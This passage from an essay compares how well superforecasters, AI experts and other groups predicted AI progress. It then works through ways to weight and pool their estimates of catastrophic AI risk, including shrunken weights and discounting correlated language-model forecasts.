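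A reader's comment on that post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2 solved five of them, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three. A quarter of the superforecasters had also expected rapid progress, predicting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts with 18 months of progress and again found superforecasters among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own March 2025 forecasts were also too low.

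Not every group underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes forecasts by 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
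| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were close on some tests, too low on others, and far too low on revenue. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. That question is more relevant to catastrophe than a test score is, because the higher rating concerns whether a model could help people create such weapons.

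The respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate over a single year as those who expected it later. So even a record on AI questions did not help to choose between their longer-term forecasts.

### One mistake or many?

Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts reply that progress on one AI ability tends to come with progress on others, so the many misses may amount to one big error about the speed of AI progress between 2022 and 2026. In their view, good forecasters sometimes make such errors, and their next forecasts may still be accurate.

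We can estimate the size of this effect from the tournament. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflected a single surprise, it would favor them by only about 3 to 1. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because the same models and methods drove progress on all four measures.

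The reply is less convincing for errors that continued after forecasters had seen earlier results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year of Steinhardt's contest, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Another explanation, from Astral Codex Ten, is that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may work worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data.

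However, Sempere cites Dan Luu's review of old predictions, which found that people who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did badly. Those who knew their subject deeply and habitually learned from their mistakes did better. This favors giving extra weight to people who understand AI well, but not to everyone with a bold theory about it.

Another of Astral Codex Ten's examples should not count as a miss yet. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, that year. No independent confirmation of an AI solution seems to be public. Even a confirmed solution would do little to separate the groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the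 chance were the same each year for 15 years, it would be about 6% per year, close to the forecasters' 5%.

Underestimating how fast AI progresses is also different from underestimating how dangerous it is. Even when both groups in the tournament assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the experts' median probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters'. Correcting the superforecasters' views about timing would therefore close only part of the gap.

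In the 2023 project, the skeptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. They mainly disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, which no resolved question has tested. The Institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should count for estimates about 2100.

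One tournament question due in 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### What the weights do to estimates of 1% and 10%

For the two forecasters at the start, the choice of weights has a large effect.

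| Weights | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for the lower estimate | 3.25% | 1.8% |
| Equal | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 to 1 for the higher estimate | 7.75% | 5.8% |

Weighting the lower estimate 3 to 1 in a linear pool has almost the same effect as keeping equal weights and switching to a log-odds pool. Doing both reduces the combined estimate from 5.5% to 1.8%.

The last row matters because the user's choice of record can change which forecaster gets more weight. The forecaster who says 1% might have the better record on general political questions, while the one who says 10% might have the better record on AI progress. In that case, weighting by the AI record would raise the combined estimate instead of lowering it.

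### Shrinking the weights

A user who thinks that some skill carries over, but not all of it, can move the weights part of the way back to equality:

Shrunken weight = equal weight + c × (full weight − equal weight)

Here c is the share of a forecaster's measured advantage that the user expects to remain on the new question. At c = 1 the record counts fully, and at c = 0 all forecasters get the same weight. In the example, the lower estimate gets a weight of 0.75 at c = 1 and 0.5 at c = 0. At c = 0.5 its weight is 0.625, and the combined estimate is 4.4% in a linear pool and 2.4% in a log-odds pool.

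Part of any measured advantage is luck, which reduces c, and c falls further if only part of the remaining skill applies to the new subject and time horizon. If 60% of the advantage is skill and 30% of that skill carries over, c is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The weight on the lower estimate is then 0.545, and the pooled estimates are 5.1% and 2.9%, close to the results for equal weights.

Researchers can estimate the first factor by checking whether the same people do well on different sets of questions. Nobody has measured the second factor for human extinction, so the user has to guess it. It should be higher for a question about next year's AI systems than for one about 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Their records would cover a more relevant subject, but still not a relevant period.

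The second factor could be negative. If the habits that produce good short-term records lead people to underestimate sudden change, the forecasters with the best ordinary records would do worse than others on catastrophe questions. The results on AI progress make this hard to dismiss, but the overall tie in the tournament gives little reason to assume it. Equal weights are reasonable when we don't know whether a good ordinary record predicts better or worse forecasts on catastrophe questions.

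### Why 100 models should not get 100 votes

Equal weighting raises another problem when a panel includes many language models. Suppose 100 models estimate a risk at 10% and ten people estimate it at 1%. If each estimate gets equal weight, the linear pool gives 9.2%, so the people barely affect the result.

But the models probably share many errors. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 models count as only about two independent forecasters. If the people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the ten people count as about 3.6. Weighting the two groups by these numbers gives 4.2% instead of 9.2%. The calculation assumes that each model is as accurate as each person and that the two groups do not share errors.

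In practice, the groups probably share errors, because models can repeat estimates that people have published. If the models' 10% came from a survey of AI researchers, a pool that included both the models and the survey would count the researchers twice. The user would do better to include only the survey, unless the models had reached their estimates some other way.

### Choosing between full, shrunken and equal weights, or a range

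Full weights suit questions that closely resemble those in the record. A user has good reason, for example, to rely on people who have forecast many elections well when the question is about an election next year. Using full weights for extinction by 2100 means assuming that skill on ordinary questions carries over completely, and no evidence supports that.

Shrunken weights let the record count for something without making that assumption. But c is a guess, and a user who wants a particular answer can choose c to get it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the temptation. Two AI forecasting systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced through checks on data centers, at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the systems' competence.

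The author may well be right, and he admits that it looks bad to reject the systems the first time they challenge his views. Anyone could give the same reason for dismissing an estimate they dislike. Choosing c before seeing the forecasts would prevent this, as would publishing the results for several values of c.

Equal weights are simpler and leave less room for such choices, but the result then depends heavily on who is on the panel. An organizer who invites ten worried experts and two skeptics has determined much of the result by choosing them. Giving each group one vote reduces this problem, but the organizer must then decide what counts as a group.

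Reporting the range of estimates, here 1% to 10%, shows the disagreement that a single number would hide. On a large panel, however, one extreme answer can make the range too wide to be informative. Separate medians for experts, superforecasters and models are less sensitive to extreme answers and show how the groups' views differ.

Some decisions don't require a single estimate. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk by a tenth, and a government considers it worth the cost if it removes at least 0.05 percentage points of risk. The measure removes 0.1 points if the risk is 1% and 1 point if the risk is 10%, so the government should adopt it whatever weights it gives those estimates. If the threshold were 0.3 points, the measure would pass at 3.25% and fail at 1.8%, and the government would have to choose both the weights and the pooling method. One participant in the 2023 project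 thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of a disaster that would kill 60% of humanity called for the same response, because both were far too high.
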